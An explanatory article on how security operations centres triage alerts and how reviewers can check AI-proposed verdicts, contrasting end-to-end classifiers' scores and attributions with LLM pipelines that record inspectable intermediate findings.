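# Intermediate findings and the human review of AI security alerts

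## How security alerts are generated and reviewed

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack. Detection systems send the team alerts, which are messages that some activity, email, file or piece of code may be harmful. Each alert needs a verdict (malicious, benign or uncertain) on whether it points to a real attack. AI systems now propose many of these verdicts, and a person accepts, rejects or audits them. SANS (2026), a security training institute, surveyed 444 practitioners and found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

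A reviewer who receives only a label from an automated system has little to use in checking it. A list of findings gives the reviewer something to compare with the logs, provided the findings are true. Knowing how people investigate alerts themselves helps in judging either kind of output.

### From the sensor to the closed ticket

Security alerts come from tools that each monitor one kind of data. A network intrusion detection system checks traffic against rules for suspicious patterns, and endpoint software does the same for programs running on a laptop or server. Mail filters, insider-threat monitors and scanners for malicious packages or vulnerable code send their alerts to separate queues. In a typical security operations center (SOC), the network and endpoint alerts go to a SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store of logs and alerts where analysts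 do most of their work.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed one intrusion from the records of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker reached a Postgres database server through an account with no password, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it. The break-in set off no alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the compromised server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds. By 07:11, when an analyst recognised the incident and disconnected the server, it had generated 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for attempted web logins. About an hour later, the team confirmed through outside vendors that one of the files was malicious. By evening it had blocked external access to Postgres on certain servers, and on 23 December it took an image of the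 compromised machine for forensics. Such delays are common at the center, where post-attack investigations took 53 days on average.

Most alerts are more routine and end sooner. An analyst triages each alert when it arrives by closing it, investigating it or escalating it to a more senior colleague. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this routine at a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts during a 14-month study. For an alert about a suspicious outside address, the analyst first checks threat-intelligence services to see whether anyone has reported it as malicious. The analyst then uses the SIEM to find which internal address communicated with it around that time, a table of address leases to identify the device, and a registration portal to link the device to a person. Each lookup uses the result of the previous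 one, so analysts spend a good part of a shift copying values from one browser tab into another.

Analysts investigate alerts in different ways. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues had five junior analysts think aloud through 400 investigations at a commercial SOC. The analysts looked at the behaviour of the internal machine in 97% of investigations. They sought evidence about the alleged attack, such as the reputation of the outside address, in only 58%, and looked at related alerts in 48%. They often took sensible shortcuts. In 24 investigations they dismissed the alert because of a "404" reply, since a page that does not exist cannot have delivered anything harmful. The median investigation took four actions, but the median for alerts from real attacks was eight.

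Analysts review alerts sparingly largely because each review takes time. A single high-severity alert takes 10 to 20 minutes, according to the user study in *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated attack investigation. SANS's vendor-sponsored *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) estimates that 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks.

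Analysts usually either close an alert or escalate it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) models this as a binary choice but acknowledges that real teams also delay investigations and partially escalate alerts. When the analyst closes the case, a report with the evidence, the conclusion and the analyst's name goes into the ticket.

### Who answers for the verdict

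That signature matters more once software does part of the work. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analyst who closes a ticket is responsible for the decision even if an AI system supplied the wrong information. The analyst answers for one case at a time, under time pressure, and can usually still query the live systems.

An auditor checks verdicts afterwards, or must sign them off, and is accountable for whether the process deserves confidence. European law gives an idea of what this involves. An implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex requires cloud providers, managed security services and similar firms to assess suspicious events against criteria set in advance, reclassify events when new information turns up, and protect their logs from unauthorised changes. Independent reviews of their security must be done by people with audit competence who are outside the line of authority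 of the staff under review, and the results go to management. These reviews cover the organisation's whole approach to security, including its people and processes. They do not have to include re-examining individual alerts, so sampling closed tickets is one optional way to carry them out.

An auditor who reviews alerts months later has only the records the SOC kept. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring tool merged repeated scanning alerts into summaries to save analysts' time, but the summaries left out which machines the attacker had scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of one set of 14.4 million alerts until they went back to the raw connection logs. The centre deletes those logs after two years.

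### Why most alerts are false

A true positive is an attack that the detector flags, and a false positive is a benign event that it flags. A false negative is an attack that it lets through, and a true negative is a benign event that it rightly leaves alone. Three rates follow from the counts:

- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of attacks that the detector catches.
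- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of alerts that are real.
- False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives), the share of benign events that set off an alert.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) expresses the false positive rate as Pr(A|¬I), the probability of an alert given no intrusion. An analyst reviewing a queue of alerts wants to know the precision, which is the probability of an intrusion given an alert. When attacks are rare, precision can be low even if the false positive rate is low.

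Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 events are attacks. A detector with 99% recall catches 99 of them. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alerts, because it applies to 999,900 benign events. The queue then holds roughly 1,099 alerts, of which 99 are real, so precision is about 9%. Perfect recall would add only one real alert and leave precision at about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise precision to about 50%. To reach 90%, the detector could raise no more than 11 false alerts across the million events.

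The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that the problem persists and that people still misjudge how low a false alarm rate has to be. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 works, calls the problem a primary driver of alert fatigue. It also distorts any measure of reviewers' performance. A reviewer who closed every alert in the example as benign would be right 91% of the time and miss every attack.

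Real queues can be even more lopsided. Of the 14.4 million alerts that the supercomputing centre's network monitor produced between December 2020 and July 2022, Yang and colleagues tied 1,114, or about 0.01%, to successful attacks. The Postgres intrusion alone would account for 1,101 of those. Failed attacks produced another 27% of all alerts, and the researchers could not confidently determine a cause for 24%. A queue also contains no false negatives, or missed attacks. Of the 11 successful attacks that the study matched against the alert data, 4 were undetectable from network alerts, so reviewing the alerts more carefully would not have found them.

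The largest group, 49%, were benign triggers, the field's term for alerts where the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as a weak encryption key on a machine that was about to be retired. Whether to count these as false positives is partly a matter of convention. The log looks the same whether or not the activity is legitimate, so a reviewer needs to know about the organisation to tell the difference.

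### How well analysts explain their own verdicts

A reviewer may ask whether a verdict is right, whether the reasons for it identify what actually happened, and whether the reviewer can defend the decision to someone else, such as a customer, manager or auditor, using what is on record. An analyst can reach a correct verdict by luck or habit, or know the true cause but write nothing that would convince a colleague.

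In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) compared how often analysts working without AI judged alerts correctly with how often they explained them correctly. In April 2025 they gave 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe six cases drawn from that SOC's own alerts, all several weeks old. The analysts had their usual SIEM, the internal database of devices, and 30 minutes for all six cases. For each case they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in free text. Three researchers then graded the explanations on whether they showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst. They never counted an explanation as correct if the verdict was wrong.

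| Case | Truth | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by an internal vulnerability scanner | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic that a special firewall rule permits | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's control server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks, 31,518 events | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi retransmissions flagged as malicious | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
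| Malicious PowerShell script, quarantined | Real | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right (83%). They explained 57 of those correct verdicts, but only 22 of the explanations (39%) named the root cause. (The per-case counts add up to 23, one more than the paper's total.) The analysts therefore gave both a correct verdict and the root cause in 31% of the 72 decisions.

The vulnerability scan was easy because one entry in the device database identified the scanner. The developer traffic was easy to judge but nearly impossible to explain. One analyst correctly called it a false alarm and gave the reason as "download Ubuntu". This was technically true, but this SOC treats software downloads as alarms that need further scrutiny, so the reason would have supported the opposite verdict. The only accepted answer was "developer test", and one of the three graders marked even that as too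 vague.

The other two false alarms were hard both to judge and to explain. In the Wi-Fi case, the clues were spread across several log fields, and analysts blamed irrelevant proxy events or guessed at what the user had been doing. In the connectivity case, they faced more than 31,000 events and tended to overlook the one domain name that explained them. The paper's table lists this second alert as a trivial false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because the machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine verdicts counted as correct were mistaken.

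Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the device database. More experienced or more confident participants did not give better explanations, and one of the weakest sets of explanations came from someone with more than ten years in IT. The strongest analysts compared several log fields and checked them against the database.

Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided the correct verdicts more than explicit reasoning did. They may be right, but there are simpler explanations. Participants had five minutes per case, which most said was too short. They worked alone, although 92% said they normally consult colleagues when unsure. The researchers also acknowledge that some analysts knew the cause but phrased it badly. The 39% figure may therefore understate what the analysts understood. It is a better guide to what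 they would have written in the ticket, which is all an auditor would see.

The study is a limited human baseline and does not claim to generalise beyond its one site. It used six hand-picked cases, two of which were real attacks, a far higher share than in any ordinary queue. Answering "false alarm" every time would have scored 67%. On the two real attacks, the analysts gave 19 correct answers out of 24, called the attack a false alarm four times and left one answer blank. A search through 257 documents found only one earlier study that had asked working analysts to justify their verdicts in a comparable way, and it had four participants.

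Nobody in the exercise had help from AI, which the rules forbade. Systems that propose verdicts to analysts come in two broad designs. An end-to-end classifier goes from raw data to a verdict in one learned step, and the reviewer typically receives a label and a confidence score. It produces no findings along the way for anyone to inspect, though attribution methods can estimate afterwards which inputs most influenced the verdict. A decomposed pipeline splits the judgement into stages, such as gathering evidence, interpreting it and deciding, and each stage has its own output. Those outputs include intermediate findings, which are specific claims, such as "this host contacted that address at 02:14", that a reviewer can check against the log separately from the verdict.

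## Why a label and a score give reviewers little to check

### What the classifier takes in and returns

An end-to-end classifier learns from labelled examples to turn a list of numbers into a label and a score. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. Its input is a group of similar alerts from Suricata, a network monitor that works from hand-written rules. The fields include the number of alerts, the ports, the rule that fired, and how closely each attribute resembles those of earlier alerts. A neural network combines the fields and returns probabilities for "important" and "irrelevant" that add up to one.

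The classifier produces only more lists of numbers between its input and its output. An analyst who sees "important, 0.92" and doubts it can therefore either accept the verdict anyway or investigate the alert from scratch. If the analyst then reaches the opposite conclusion, they cannot see where their analysis differed from the classifier's, so they cannot tell whether they overlooked something that influenced the classifier or the classifier is wrong.

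### What a score of 0.92 means

The score does carry information, but it is about a group of alerts. A detector is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of attacks, so that about 92% of the alerts it scores at 0.92 are real. To test this, researchers run the detector on cases with known answers, sort the results into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of attacks there. A plot of one against the other is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number, summing over the bins:

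ECE = Σ (share of all alerts in the bin) × |share of attacks in the bin − average score in the bin|

If a perfectly calibrated detector gives 1,000 alerts a score of 0.92, 920 are attacks and 80 are not, but the reviewer sees the same score on all of them. A detector can even be perfectly calibrated without telling alerts apart, as it would be if it scored every alert 0.09 in the earlier queue, where 9% of alerts were real.

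A low average error can also hide inaccurate scores. Suppose only 850 of those 1,000 alerts are attacks, and another 9,000 alerts sit in a low-scoring bin with no calibration error. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007, which looks excellent, but false alarms in the top bin are nearly twice as common as the score implies.

Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, found a version of this problem in detectors that scan supercomputer logs for faults rather than attacks, using similar methods. They measured the average confidence of the wrong verdicts alone. In one family of small neural networks, accuracy was above 99.9% and expected calibration error (ECE) was tiny, yet confidence on errors rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 as the networks grew. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, barely helped. For a detector called NeuralLog, it lowered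 confidence on errors from 0.990 to 0.975 on one set of logs. Their own method, which reduces the score when the detector's internal state looks unlike its state during earlier correct verdicts, lowered the figure to 0.509, close to a coin toss. Such a score gives a reviewer a better idea of which verdicts to doubt, but no evidence to examine.

Some detectors do better without this repair. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) reports an average confidence of 0.91 for correct verdicts and 0.73 for wrong ones. Reviewers can use that gap to decide which alerts to look at first.

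Calibration also depends on the data used to measure it. A model may be overconfident on one kind of input and underconfident on another, and *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out that the two errors can cancel in a reliability diagram. Calibration can also fail when the share of positive cases changes, as happened to a rocket engine fault detector in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025). Suppose a security detector gives an alert a score of 0.92, or odds of 11.5 to 1. If engineers calibrated the detector on data where half the cases were attacks, but attacks make up 1% of the real queue, the odds fall by a factor of 99, to about 0.12 to 1. The alert then has roughly a 10% chance of being real, assuming attacks and benign cases otherwise look the same.

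Even when a score is sound, analysts need a rule for acting on it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* simulates three ways of showing a detector's output, using network records from the public UNSW-NB15 benchmark as the alerts. It runs each display with two models, a logistic regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees), and uses a fixed threshold in place of an analyst.

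| Display | Simulated analyst escalates at | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Raw score of 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score | Raw score of 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated score with a recommendation | Calibrated score of 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

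The last threshold assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If an alert has probability *p* of being real, closing it has an expected loss of 10*p* and escalating it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so escalating is better once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 0.0909. With errors weighted this way, the third display cut the total loss by 83% for the logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, compared with the label alone.

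Most of that gain may have nothing to do with calibration, because the third display changed the score and the threshold together, and no condition applied the low threshold to raw scores. A safety rule also escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, but it can never change a decision because those alerts are already far above the 0.0909 threshold. The harm from raw scores comes from the assumption that analysts who see them will wait for a score of 0.7 before escalating. With the random forest, that assumption added only 109 missed attacks and slightly lowered the total cost. The paper leaves a proposed study with 40 participants to future work. In any case, a better threshold would send more alerts to investigators, who would start each one with no findings.

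### High scores for the wrong reasons

A detector can do well on a data set by using features that have nothing to do with attacks, a problem called shortcut learning. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of data in which most attacks come from one region of the network. A model trained on it may learn that region's address range instead of how attacks behave. Arp, Quiring and colleagues found spurious correlations of this sort in 20% of 30 papers from leading security conferences.

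*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) documents a case of shortcut learning in data from a test network of Internet-of-Things devices. The data set held 3.6 million flows, each a summary of one connection. A single machine produced 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories, and the people who built the data set recorded each category during a separate period.

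One category was DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through what look like ordinary name lookups. Three of the four models caught 27.78% of the beacons when given all 75 features, but none caught any when given only the 55 features that describe how the traffic behaves. Roy and Minu conclude that the models had memorised the attacker's address. Their comparison does show that the models had learned nothing useful from the beacons' behaviour, but it does not isolate the effect of the address, because it also removed ports and protocol details.

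Recording times offered an even stronger shortcut. In ARP spoofing, an attacker impersonates another device on the local network. LightGBM, a decision-tree model, detected 36% of ARP spoofing flows from behaviour alone and 99.5% when it also had the timestamps. Those timestamps would not help it detect attacks on a live network the following month.

A score would not have exposed either shortcut. The test data came from the same network and recording periods as the training data, so the shortcuts worked there too, and a reliability diagram drawn from it could look perfect. Finding a shortcut requires changing the inputs and seeing what happens, which an analyst with ten minutes to review one alert cannot do. Jacobs, a networking researcher, ran such an experiment on a classifier that separates VPN traffic from other traffic. Altering the packet headers at three suspect positions left its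 F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.955. Altering 128 positions cut it to 0.398. The headers contained so many clues that the classifier could do without any three of them.

### Dividing the score among the features

One attribution method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from a baseline, which is the model's average output over a set of reference cases. It then adds the alert's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over the possible orders, usually by approximation. The contributions add up to the score:

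score = baseline + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature *n*

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the alert and runs them through the classifier. It then fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. They describe the classifier's behaviour only for alerts similar to this one, and because the copies are altered at random, two runs can give different explanations.

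Take an invented alert with the label "data theft" and a score of 0.92:

| Part of the score | Contribution | Running total | What the reviewer can look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.05 | 0.05 | Nothing about this alert |
| Bytes sent | +0.40 | 0.45 | The volume in the firewall log |
| Rare destination | +0.35 | 0.80 | Earlier contacts with the address |
| Hour of day | +0.12 | 0.92 | The time of the connection |

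The reviewer can confirm the three feature values in a few minutes. The laptop did send 6 gigabytes, no other machine has contacted that address in 90 days, and the transfer began at 02:14. These facts don't establish theft, because a new off-site backup service would also send a lot of data at night to an unfamiliar address, and it would get the same score of 0.92. The link between these features and theft exists only in the model's weights, so the reviewer can't check a contribution of 0.40 against the logs. To decide whether this was theft, the reviewer has to find out which program sent the data, what the files were and whether anyone had approved the transfer. The table does identify the right connection to investigate, which the score alone did not.

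The contributions also don't show how features work together. Suppose a large transfer alone would raise the score by 0.15, a rare destination alone by 0.10, and the two together by 0.75. Bytes sent then adds 0.15 if counted first and 0.65 if counted second, which averages to 0.40. The rare destination adds 0.10 or 0.60, which averages to 0.35. These averages match the table above, but a model in which bytes sent always adds 0.40 and the rare destination always adds 0.35 would produce the same table, so a reviewer cannot tell from it whether a large transfer to a familiar address would have set off the alert.

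Real features can be harder to look up than these. In one SHAP explanation from Tallinn, the score rose from a baseline of 0.02 to 1.00, and the main contributors included two port numbers and a feature called "SignatureIDSimilarity". The ports are in the log, but the similarity is a number between 0 and 1 that clustering software produces to measure how often the same detection rule turns up in comparable groups of alerts. Kalakoti and colleagues describe the baseline as the average of all predictions, but half of their data consisted of important alerts, so that average should be near 0.5. They may have used a different reference set, which alone would change every contribution.

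The same researchers compared SHAP and LIME with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 2,000 alerts. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the real input with its activity on a reference input.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers reset random groups of features to a baseline value and correlated the change in the model's output with the contributions the method had assigned to those features. To measure stability, they compared each alert with close neighbours that had the same verdict and recorded the largest change in the explanation, so lower is better. They also asked the university's analysts which five features mattered most and counted how many appeared in each method's top five.

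| Method | Faithfulness (correlation) | Instability (largest change) | Analysts' features in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 34% |

SHAP and LIME, the two best-known methods, reflected this classifier's behavior only loosely, and LIME's explanations changed a good deal between near-identical alerts. DeepLIFT was clearly better in both respects. The last column is harder to interpret because explanations score higher when they match what analysts expect. If the classifier had relied on a shortcut, a faithful explanation would have scored badly. The analysts only supplied the list of features. Human studies of attributions test whether explanations change people's decisions, but nobody tested that here.

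### Explanations built for security data

An earlier project tried to fit explanations to the way many security detectors work. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, looked at detectors that learn only from normal activity and return only "abnormal" or "normal". Such a detector has never seen an attack, so they argued that an explanation should cover why it did not accept the case as normal. DeepAID searches for the most similar case that the detector would accept, changing as few features as possible, and lists the differences. For a flagged case *x*, it looks for the reference *x\** that minimises

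distance between *x\** and *x* + λ × (number of features changed)

on condition that the detector classes *x\** as normal. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours short explanations.

One example in the DeepAID paper is a machine scanning its local network for other devices. DeepAID listed five differences between the machine's traffic and the reference. For instance, the machine had sent about 100,000 packets in five seconds, compared with about 10,000 in the reference, and the packets were almost all the same length. A person had to interpret these numbers as a possible scan, and the paper gives that interpretation in a separate column headed "Expert's understanding".

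DeepAID was more impressive as a debugging tool. Some false alarms had feature values around 10²⁸, far too large for the traffic they described. Han and colleagues traced these values to an approximation in the code that computed the features and replaced it with an exact calculation. False alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, and the number of attacks detected fell by only 0.17%.

DeepAID's evaluation involved no analysts and used labels from existing data sets in place of expert feedback. DeepAID also explains only anomalies, on the grounds that operators cannot keep up even with those. It would not help an auditor find missed attacks among the "normal" verdicts.

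Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, produced something closer to what an analyst would call evidence. PROVEX adds explanations to Kairos, a detector that turns a computer's audit log into a graph of programs, files and network addresses, linked by events. Kairos tries to predict the type of each event from what came before and treats a poor prediction as suspicious. PROVEX then estimates which events contributed most to the alert. For an attack staged in 2018 in a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, the top three were:

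- the web server starting a command shell (weight 0.85)
- the shell acting on a file called /tmp/lib.so (0.79)
- the shell connecting to an outside address (0.72)

A reviewer can look for each of these events in the log. Any analyst would also find a web server starting a shell suspicious, but would have to interpret "bytes sent: +0.40".

Dhanuka and Rastogi evaluated the detector's behaviour. When they deleted the first event from the input, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared, while deleting a low-ranked event lowered the score by 3%. Removing all the highlighted events lowered the model's output by 0.82 on average (comprehensiveness). Keeping only those events left a gap of 0.15 from the original output (sufficiency, for which lower is better). All these results come from one attack in one data set.

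The detector also flagged some harmless but unusual system maintenance, and PROVEX explained those alerts too. Dhanuka and Rastogi warn that such an explanation might justify a false positive, although it might also help an analyst spot the model's mistake. They acknowledge they ran no formal user study and based their claims about usability on intuition and limited feedback.

### The case for end-to-end models

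End-to-end classifiers can be very accurate. The one in Tallinn classified 3,985 of 4,000 test alerts correctly and missed only one important alert, although half of the test alerts were important, which is not true of any real queue. Roy and Minu found that every model except the simple linear one caught more than 99.8% of floods, network scans and database attacks from traffic behaviour alone, so shortcuts do not explain all of the field's success. Scores can also be well calibrated. *Meta-Quantum Ensemble Framework for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16% on one benchmark and 0.04% on another.

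Models that output a label and a score are also fast, because each verdict takes one pass through a fixed calculation. PROVEX adds three to five seconds for each event it explains, and explaining a whole alert can take tens of seconds. A SOC that must score millions of events cannot explain them all at that rate.

The third advantage of a learned model is that it has fewer hand-made stages that can go wrong. When people decide in advance what to extract from the data, they can make a mistake or discard something useful. The faulty code that Han and colleagues found was in the hand-written part of the system, before the learned model. A model that learned directly from packets would have had no such code, but few security classifiers work this way. The models in Tallinn and in the Internet-of-Things study both start from features that people chose, so they keep some of this risk and still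 give the reviewer no findings.

These advantages matter most when attacks are frequent, fast and easy to recognise. A reviewer can confirm a flood or a port scan by glancing at the traffic, so they need little more than the label. But checking the label on a quiet transfer to an unfamiliar address takes a full investigation.

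## How a decomposed pipeline produces findings a reviewer can inspect

A decomposed pipeline does much of that investigation before a reviewer opens the alert, and it stores what it finds along the way. In recent systems, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) usually plans the searches and interprets the results, while ordinary software runs the searches. *CORTEX* (2025) divides the work into four stages, in which language models coordinate the case, pick a workflow for that type of alert, gather evidence and write a report. Other systems use more or fewer stages, but most go through the same six steps.

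### From the first question to the verdict

| Step | Input | Output | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the questions | The alert and a list of available logs | A plan, such as "is this a normal hour for this account?" | Whether an important question is missing |
| Query the sources | The plan | Searches of particular logs | The search terms, machines and time window |
| Record the results | The replies from the logs | Stored entries, including empty and failed searches | Each entry against the original log |
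| Derive findings | The stored entries | Claims about what happened | The arithmetic, and the entries each claim cites |
| Weigh the findings | The claims for and against an attack | A reasoned case, or a request for more evidence | Which claims decided the case and which gaps remain |
| Give a verdict | The reasoned case | Malicious, benign or uncertain | Whether the verdict follows from the claims |

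A gap in the plan is easy to miss later. If the pipeline never looks up which program opened a connection, none of its findings will mention the program. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, let a language model choose up to four prepared database queries, write one of its own and pick keywords for a text search. Their software runs only queries that read data, restricts them to the time around the alert and returns at most five rows per query. It also stores the plan and the results, so a reviewer can see how little of the log the later steps received.

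The record should also include the searches that found nothing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDA, a pipeline that writes everything to a ledger its components can add to but not overwrite. Ordinary software enters the search results and notes whether each search found records, found nothing or failed. Before building AIDA, the researchers gave the same alerts to five simpler language-model setups. Four of the five each dismissed at least 88% of the real attacks for which none of their own searches had returned a record. A search can come back empty because nothing happened or because it covered the wrong account or hour.

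AIDA divides the weighing of evidence among three models. The first proposes a verdict and cites the ledger entries behind it. A checking model (a language model that reviews another's verdict) receives the evidence but not the first model's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third model then decides or triggers another round of searches. The third model may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack, and may close one only on evidence of a harmless explanation or after a sufficiently complete search.

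### Records, facts, interpretations and verdicts

The output of such a pipeline contains four kinds of statement, and interfaces often mix them:

- A raw record is a log entry as the sensor wrote it.
- A computed fact, such as a total or a first appearance, follows from the records by a fixed calculation.
- An interpretation is the model's claim about what the facts mean.
- The verdict is the decision on the alert.

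In a single sentence, one of Eilertsen and colleagues' runs reported 286 failed logins by a user called "daryl" from the address 127.0.0.1 and described them as a strong sign of "credential abuse". The user name and address come from raw records, 286 is a count, and "credential abuse" is an interpretation. The run's verdict was "malicious".

A reviewer can confirm the user name and the address by opening a few log lines, and the count by repeating the search. The interpretation needs more thought, because 127.0.0.1 is the address that a computer uses for itself. A login page that passes every attempt to a mail program on the same server could leave that address in the log, no matter who made the attempt. The interpretation is probably right, since the people who built the data set did stage a password-guessing attack during that period. But the finding does not identify where the attack came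 from, so a reviewer who wanted to block the attacker would need a different record.

### Refuting one finding

Take again the invented laptop that sent 6 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at 02:14, and suppose that its owner's account had logged in to the company network at 01:52. A pipeline could investigate the alert and store the following, with all times in UTC:

| No. | Statement | Kind | Rests on |
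|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The account logged in at 01:52 | Record | Login log |
| 2 | The laptop read 3,200 files from the finance folder, starting at 02:03 | Record | File log |
| 3 | The laptop sent 6 gigabytes to the address, starting at 02:14 | Record | Firewall log |
| 4 | A search for an approved transfer found nothing | Record of an empty search | Ticket system |
| 5 | The account's other logins in the past 90 days all fell between 07:00 and 18:30 | Computed fact | Login log |
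| 6 | No other machine has contacted the address in 90 days | Computed fact | Firewall log |
| 7 | Someone else is using the account | Interpretation | 1, 5 |
| 8 | Someone is taking the files out of the company's control | Interpretation | 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 9 | Malicious | Verdict | 7, 8 |

The reviewer checks the travel calendar and learns that the account's owner flew to Singapore on Sunday. She logged in from the company's Singapore office at 09:52 local time. Statement 5 is still true, but it no longer supports statement 7, and the verdict depended on both statements 7 and 8. Statement 8 still stands, because an employee can steal files during working hours, so the reviewer changes the verdict to "uncertain".

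The table also shows that the pipeline never checked which program sent the data, so the reviewer can look that up next. The laptop's log identifies the sender as a backup program that the IT department installed on travellers' machines that week, and the address belongs to the backup company. That refutes statement 8 and provides a harmless explanation, so the reviewer can close the alert as benign. If the program had been a personal file-sharing tool, "malicious" might still have been right, but for a different reason. The company would then have had to investigate an employee, and resetting a stolen password would not have helped.

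With only the score of 0.92, the reviewer could not have used the news from Singapore in this way. Subtracting the 0.12 that the attribution table gave to the hour of day would not be reliable either, because the features may interact. A reviewer can reliably revise a verdict based on its findings only if the verdict actually depends on the findings listed.

Tsegai and colleagues published a trace in which a checking model caught a similar mistake. An employee's mail account had seven logins in three minutes from one internal address. The first model classified the logins as too fast for a person and proposed an attack as the explanation, with a confidence of 0.95. The checking model accepted the records but rejected the interpretation, because there were no failed or external logins and a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The third model correctly closed the alert.

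### Findings about insiders

This design suits insider threats, because the attacker is an employee with legitimate access and the evidence is spread over several logs. *Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example with three kinds of agent, each a language model that has its own role and can use software tools. A "Decomposer" reads three sample entries from each type of log and divides the job into subtasks, such as checking logins, websites and removable drives. A "Tool Builder" writes a small Python program for each subtask, for example to count how often a user normally logs in. Two "Executors" then use the programs separately, compare their reasoning and revise their answers until they agree or reach the limit on rounds.

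The auditor receives one line for each subtask. In a data-leak case from a simulated company, the output gave these findings:

- The user logged in four times, which was above average.
- The user visited an untrusted website, a page on wikileaks.org.
- The user's drive activity was normal.

The verdict was "malicious", based on the website the user visited. An auditor could confirm the visit in the web log. Because the output lists findings as well as a label, the auditor would also notice that it omits the average number of logins and includes no finding that the user sent anything to the site.

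With GPT-3.5 as the underlying model, Audit-LLM reached an accuracy of 96.1% on one version of the simulated company's logs. The researchers then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 96.1% |
| Without the debate between Executors | 94.6% |
| Without the tools | 87.1% |
| Without the Decomposer | 83.4% |
| Decision in one step, without intermediate reasoning | 70.6% |
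| Language model with a basic prompt only | 66.2% |

Working in steps therefore mattered far more than the debate. The accuracy would not carry over to a real company, because attacks made up a much larger share of the test data than of a real log. Song and colleagues cut the benign samples to fewer than 20,000, from a data set with 32.8 million benign entries. Their reported rates imply about 1.6 benign cases for each malicious one in the test. If one case in 1,000 were malicious, the same recall of 95.8% and false positive rate of 3.7% would give a precision of about 2.5%.

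Song and colleagues printed three shortened outputs from Audit-LLM to show that people could understand them, but no auditor tested the system. They also ran it on 21 Linux machines for five days and staged four kinds of attack. It detected all four, but they did not report how many false alarms it raised or whether anyone used its findings.

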